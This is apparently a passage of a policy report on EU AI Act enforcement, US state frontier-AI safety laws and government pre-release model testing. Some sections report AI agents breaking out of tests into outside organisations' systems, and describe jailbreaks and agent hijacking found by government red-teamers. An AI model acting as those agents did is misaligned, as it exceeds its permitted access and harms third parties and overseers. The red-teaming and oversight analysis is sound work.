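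For a company of Meta's size, not signing mostly means extra paperwork. The Commission is also worse off, because it has no agreed format or date for receiving the company's safety evidence and has to request it piece by piece. Whether this difference in treatment persuades any company to sign will depend on how many of those requests the AI Office has the staff to send.

### Technical compliance dialogues

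Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer its questions. It received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings in which officials and company staff discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. In an official FAQ, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects them to continue, or even intensify, alongside its formal powers, which it may use where the dialogues are not enough.

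Under the Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a request, seeks access to a model or orders a change. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk during a dialogue about possible measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct in return for an end to the investigation.

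### The formal powers

*Article 91*, as reproduced by RGPD, lets the Commission demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office doesn't need to suspect a violation first, so it can use requests for routine supervision. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026).

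**Model evaluations.** Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if a developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, set out what access it can demand, including access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure on which the model runs. This access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. Officials may require the provider to switch off logging of their work, because it could otherwise learn which questions the testers ask and train the model to answer them well.

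The Commission will find it harder to secure independent experts than to secure access to models. Few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model properly, and some of them test models for developers for a living. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months.

**Corrective measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The procedural rules let it act much faster, through interim measures that include keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

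The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's official text, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores an information request, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" or refuses access for an evaluation. If a company told the AI Office that it ran 3,000 trials when it ran 300, the Commission could fine it for the false answer even if the model turned out to be harmless. Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all these offences. The lower ceiling that Christoph gives for them, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, comes from a different article, on false information given to national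 authorities.

The word "incomplete" is especially useful to an authority because it covers omissions. A company that leaves an embarrassing test out of its system card may face criticism, but it can be fined for leaving out the same test when the AI Office has formally asked for all tests on a subject.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can also see the evidence against it, with protection for other companies' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to act. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading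 information.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

Officials may not notice that a model has become dangerous, so the Act gives outside scientists a way to warn them. The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Its *AI Scientific Panel* page lists them, with no more than three from any country. Most work in universities. They serve in a personal capacity and sign confidentiality declarations.

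If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but nobody has classified it that way, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then use any of its powers to investigate. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model without first finding that the company's answers were insufficient. It can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which brings it under Article 55. The panel can separately ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its own work.

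An alert from the panel leads to an inquiry only if the Commission decides to act on it. Still, the Commission would find it hard to defend ignoring a reasoned warning from the EU's own experts if something later went wrong. The panel also depends on what its members can find out. Most of them have no access to unreleased models, and an expert who learns something through work for a developer may have a duty to keep it secret. One panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

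### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

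The Commission did not send requests to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said it had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not say at the time whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies. According to accounts of the Euronews story in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had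 voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information.

In Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name any company. She seems to have been describing the wider round that began in August. According to Constantin, Virkkunen had told the scientific panel five days earlier that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics.

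The Commission described the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic more precisely on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked them about:

- all instances in which models breached containment
- whether the breaches affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices

The first question is well chosen because it also covers incidents that newspapers had not reported. If either company leaves out another breakout, it risks a fine for an incomplete answer. The panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control. The Commission's statement doesn't mention a qualified alert, the panel's strongest tool, so the panel appears to have influenced the inquiry without issuing one.

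These were almost certainly formal requests under Article 91. The November statement doesn't cite the article, but it uses the Act's term, "requests for information", and Virkkunen presented such requests as enforcement of the Act. The requests did not open formal proceedings, which are a separate step towards a possible fine, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January.

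### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), also excludes models used before then solely for "research, development and prototyping activities". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one a company has put into service.

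An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

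The wording of the Act partly supports the Commission. The exemption for testing excludes tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that is breaking into another company's computers is plainly operating in those conditions, even if nobody intended it to. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that arise from development. But that duty applies only to providers of models on the EU market, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. Scannell's argument is therefore strong for that model, but weaker for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

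If the exemption applies, the EU will have little power over internal use. The AI Office could still ask how a company assesses and contains the models it sells, but the company could refuse questions about a model it has not yet released. The AI Office could then learn of the next breakout only when the developer or the victim announces it.

### Dialogue or enforcement

The AI Office's small size is the best argument for starting with dialogue. Before its powers took effect, the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety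 unit, it would have about 80 people, or between two and three for each company that received a request in August. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Dialogue also helps because officials don't always know what to ask. An engineer can explain in an hour why a test result is misleading, while lawyers are likely to answer a formal request cautiously. Companies may admit doubts in a meeting that they would never put in a document that could be used to support a fine. If a structured dialogue ends in binding commitments, the public gets a safer model without waiting years for a court judgment.

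But officials have less protection against a misleading answer in an informal meeting, because the fines in Article 101 are designed for formal requests. Meetings also leave little record that outsiders can use to judge the regulator. A company that often talks to the AI Office may face fewer formal questions than one that doesn't, as some developers did in August. That is reasonable if officials already have the answers in writing, but risky if they have mostly received reassurances.

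Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in support of using the formal powers early. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The team behind those cases had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition law, so the AI Office may struggle to repeat the effect.

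The events of 2026 are a reason to use formal requests early. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and the AI Office had spent a year in dialogue with providers, the two companies' voluntary disclosures still left out information the Office needed. A written request takes far fewer resources than an evaluation and makes the company responsible for the accuracy of its answer. Dialogue is better for working out what the answer means.

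The EU does not yet have enough capacity to check whether developers' claims are true. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised a call to boost the EU's capacity for evaluating AI models, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having it operational by 2027. Until then, the AI Office will have to rely heavily on outside experts if it wants to test those claims.

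## What US state laws make developers publish and report

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so developers' legal duties to produce safety evidence come mainly from laws in three states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

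Under all three laws, a developer chooses its own safety practices and publishes them, and the state can penalise it for breaking or misstating them. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

California adopted this approach after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Its penalties would have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 requires no audits, allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It also requires less information about testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

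New York's legislature also began with a law that differed markedly from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it into line with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

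Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very capable model without having to publish a safety framework. It would still have to issue a basic report at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalties apply only to large developers, so the state cannot fine a smaller one under SB 53 for ignoring these duties.

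SB 53 covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The law does not, for example, require a developer to tell a hospital how often its model gets drug doses wrong.

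### The published framework

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights against theft
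- its management of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

California does not limit how high the thresholds can be or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it never uses them.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Outsiders could therefore spend up to 30 days comparing the developer's conduct with a framework it has already changed. The state doesn't have to approve the change or the justification.

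### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

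A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains this information. This saves developers work, but a summary of results can leave out most of what an official would need to judge them, such as the number of trials, how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities, and which tests the developer dropped. Developers also have some say over when they must publish a report, because each company decides whether a model has changed enough to need one, and its framework must explain how.

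SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They don't have to send it to the state, but keeping it should preserve evidence for an investigation.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

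SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES, California's emergency services office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing. This is the law's only routine report that can cover a model the developer has not released to the public.

A developer that makes no assessments has nothing to send, but its framework partly closes this gap. If a developer has promised in its framework to assess its internal models every quarter, it can face a penalty for skipping an assessment.

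The internal-use summaries, like incident and whistleblower reports, are exempt from requests under the California Public Records Act, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may forward incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 the state will publish annual anonymised figures on incidents and whistleblower reports. No such figures are due for the internal-use summaries, so the public won't even learn how many companies have sent one.

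### Penalties and enforcement

Only the state's Attorney General can sue under these provisions. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's ceiling is 3%. Fines on this scale will not worry the largest developers much, but a court finding that a company lied about safety might, especially if it is also seeking government contracts.

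Cal OES receives the evidence but has no power under SB 53 to inspect a model, demand the data behind a summary, or question staff. An official who finds a summary implausible can ask for more information, but the developer can decline. The Attorney General has general investigative powers but needs some reason to open a case.

### The three laws side by side

Phillips-Robins and Singer call the differences between the laws "minor but meaningful" in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026). The table draws mainly on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

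| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | Same | Same |
| State body in charge | Cal OES | A new oversight office | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
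| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Local AI rules | Overridden for catastrophic risk | Not addressed | Overridden |

The audit is the largest difference between SB 315 and SB 53. Each large developer in Illinois will need an independent auditor from January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. SB 315 sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. The audit checks whether the company has complied, so an auditor would have to give a favorable report to a company that kept a very weak promise. Illinois also makes developers file a statement of who owns them and pay fees, which SB 53 does not.

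Illinois, like California, will receive regular summaries of risk assessments for internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A developer could send both states much the same document.

Dunne (2026), writing two weeks after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, thought the three laws looked intentionally coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so the strictest state can in practice set the rule for everyone. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

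### The first year in California

For the largest developers, SB 53 mostly made existing practice mandatory. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that the major companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General enforce the promises in those frameworks, which makes their exact wording important.

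The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, saying the company did not appear to have put the safeguards required by its framework in place before the release. The framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

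OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

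Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

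The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no lawsuit or penalty appears to have followed. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a developer that breaks its own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, and the company that wrote it would argue for the looser reading.

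A similar question could have arisen over OpenAI's framework, which as of February 2026 called for halting development at the "critical" level. In August the company said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security controls. Whether pausing "some" work counts as halting development depends on the framework's exact terms, which OpenAI can change.

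Both cases show that frameworks can be specific enough for outsiders to compare them with a company's conduct, but that the most important sentence can still be too imprecise to check. In November 2026, California had not yet settled how detailed frameworks should be, and Ziosi and colleagues listed this among the choices that would shape the law for years. The state's own account of the first year is not yet available because its first annual reports are not due until January 2027.

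### Does the design reward vague promises?

A developer can comply with SB 53 on paper with either a specific or a vague promise about safety testing, but the specific promise carries more legal risk because it is easier to show that the company broke it. If a company promises to delay any release until three outside teams have failed to break its safeguards, using only two is a clear violation, whereas it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to do "appropriate" testing. The more careful company's lawyers therefore have good reason to suggest vaguer wording at the next annual review.

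Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) takes this criticism further, pointing out that a developer could lawfully publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. Because nobody outside the company has to verify compliance, the advocacy group expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, similarly called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

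Supporters, including Ziosi and colleagues, reply that SB 53 is a first step, meant to produce evidence for later rules. John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, even a bad framework is useful, because legislators can see which company wrote it and what a better one looks like.

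That argument justifies starting with SB 53 but gives little reason to stop there. Public frameworks and release reports give legislators something to compare. Legislators could learn much more about internal use from the confidential summaries, but hardly anyone can read them. Vagueness also weakens the evidence, because a state cannot learn whether a safeguard works from a document that never says what the safeguard is. A modest improvement would be to let each developer choose its own thresholds but require it to state them in terms an outsider could test.

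### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A duty to monitor would help companies notice incidents that they would otherwise miss and therefore never report.

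Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, warned that the costs could become a "moat" protecting established companies from new competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. In 2025 it had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura's objection is weak while the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become serious if California extended them to smaller ones.

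### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom had by then changed direction too. In September 2026, amid alarm about models escaping their tests, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. In the summary on the governor's website, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main recommendations are that:

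- the state, instead of the companies, sets baseline safety standards
- companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- companies report a wider range of safety incidents
- companies have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

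None of these proposals binds developers yet. The first would end the central arrangement of SB 53, under which a company can satisfy the law by keeping a weak promise. The state would then have to write standards good enough to enforce, which it avoided doing in 2025. Two new laws, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors, may provide some of the expertise it would need.

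Emergency shutdown would be the hardest power for the state to support with evidence. Officials would need to learn within hours that a model was dangerous, where it was running and whether switching it off would work. Quarterly summaries cannot provide that information in time, so the power would depend on faster incident reports and containment protocols tested beforehand.

The recommendations seem to have been influenced more by the break-ins than by anything companies filed under SB 53. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, and the best-known one became public when the victim announced it. SB 53 may still produce evidence for later rules, but after one year there is little public sign that it does.

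Legislators responded on 7 December, the first day of the new session, by introducing AB 1, which would have the state assign evaluators to large developers and let Cal OES suspend a model's training, use or release. Another bill, SB 27, would make developers report monthly how they divide their computing power among research, customers and risk reduction, with independent verification, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign the bills.

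### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace much of this state law. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. It would require transparency and incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue. Larger developers would also have to publish frameworks and undergo annual audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill gives officials no power to demand documents when they investigate an incident report.

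In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models, including the relevant parts of all three state laws. Each law lets a state agency choose whether to recognise a federal standard that is at least as strict, a choice the Act would remove. Once the agency recognises a standard, a developer can follow it instead of the state rule. In California and New York this option covers only incident reporting, while in Illinois it also covers frameworks and audits, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

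Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

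## Government testing of models before release

Under the state laws, officials read what a developer writes about its own tests. They can learn more by testing the model themselves, because they choose the questions, decide how thoroughly to test and see the raw answers. American and British officials can do this before a release only if the developer agrees. Chinese law requires most public chatbots to pass an assessment before release.

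### Agreement and access

The main American tester is CAISI, which began in 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

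Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements also cover research and testing after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. These versions let CAISI measure what a model can do rather than how well its refusals work. CAISI gets only what the developer offers, whereas the European Commission can demand source code and model weights.

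SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that CAISI also has no permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left after four days as its director because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, and Chris Fall replaced him. A company deciding whether to hand over its most dangerous model has to consider that the office's leadership could change again within months.

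The UK AI Security Institute relies on agreements too. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release, but it had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. Its staff write Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so outsiders can examine some of the tools behind its results.

### How long testers get

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their models. According to the law firm DWT (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cyber defence agency) to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. These agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give officials access for up to 30 days.

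Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). These partners get early access so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do.

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Thirty days is enough to run automated tests that officials have already built, but too short for most work that depends on people. Grading 30,000 answers by hand, for example, would occupy about 25 experts for the whole month, and a laboratory trial with novices would take longer. If the developer changes the model in the third week, officials also have to work out which results still apply.

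The threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would apparently fall outside the framework, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. A test in the last month before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests.

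The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (quoted in Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). But ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Developers therefore have reason to wonder what would happen if they declined a voluntary test.

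The administration has kept the framework secret and refused to release key documents about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, the UK institute could lose early access to American models even if no developer refused it.

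### What testers measure

CAISI focuses on national security risks, and its agreements allow it to work in classified environments. Its officials can use test questions based on secret knowledge of weapons or computer systems, which a developer's own staff could not write. But engineers without a security clearance cannot see which questions revealed a dangerous capability, so they may receive only a general warning.

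The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of an unclassified evaluation. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results on the model's hacking abilities six days later. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

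Real attackers have to combine many such skills. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. A tester who set a lower token limit might have reported that the model couldn't capture the network at all.

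Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test shows that the model can capture such a network but gives only a rough idea of how reliably. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A bank could reasonably conclude from the results that it should fix its known weaknesses soon, but not that the model would get into its network three times in ten.

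### What developers fix

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations before the institute published anything, so it is hard to credit that decision to the published test. Government testers have had a clearer effect on safeguards, where they can report specific flaws for the developer to fix.

In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past safety mechanisms with simple deceptions, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses too, according to SecureWorld.

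After a developer fixes a weakness in its safeguards, testers need to check the fix, but routine technical problems can prevent this. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes the UK institute's attack on the model's cyber safeguards. The institute's specialists needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers could not confirm that the final safeguards worked.

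That card shows that the safeguards once failed and that OpenAI changed them, but not whether the changes were enough. An authority that receives such a card should ask for the missing retest. It should also ask whether the testers tried new attacks or only repeated the old one, because a developer can block a known jailbreak without fixing the weakness it exploits.

### What the public learns

The public knows how many evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026, but very little about what most of them found. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility depends on whether its assessments change what companies release, rather than on how many models it has evaluated. Outsiders can judge this only for the few evaluations that a developer or CAISI has chosen to describe.

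CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them or its cooperation for future tests. These reports are useful to buyers, but a buyer who sees a detailed government report on a Chinese model and none on an American one may wrongly conclude that testers found nothing wrong with the American model.

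The UK institute publishes more, though not everything. It reports on named models and also combines results across developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. For two models released six months apart, the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. These results show policymakers that safeguards can improve quickly and that determined attackers still bypass them. Most of the results are anonymous, so a public buyer cannot use the report to choose between two products.

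Testers sometimes have good reason to keep details secret. A full account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers, and a published set of test questions loses its value once developers can train on it. But a short statement could give the model's name, the test dates, the access testers had and whether the developer changed anything, without creating either problem. Buyers would learn something even from a statement that testers ran out of time.

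### The audits in the White House accord

After the summer's incidents, the White House turned to auditors whom the companies hire themselves. The accord that Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a two-page document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

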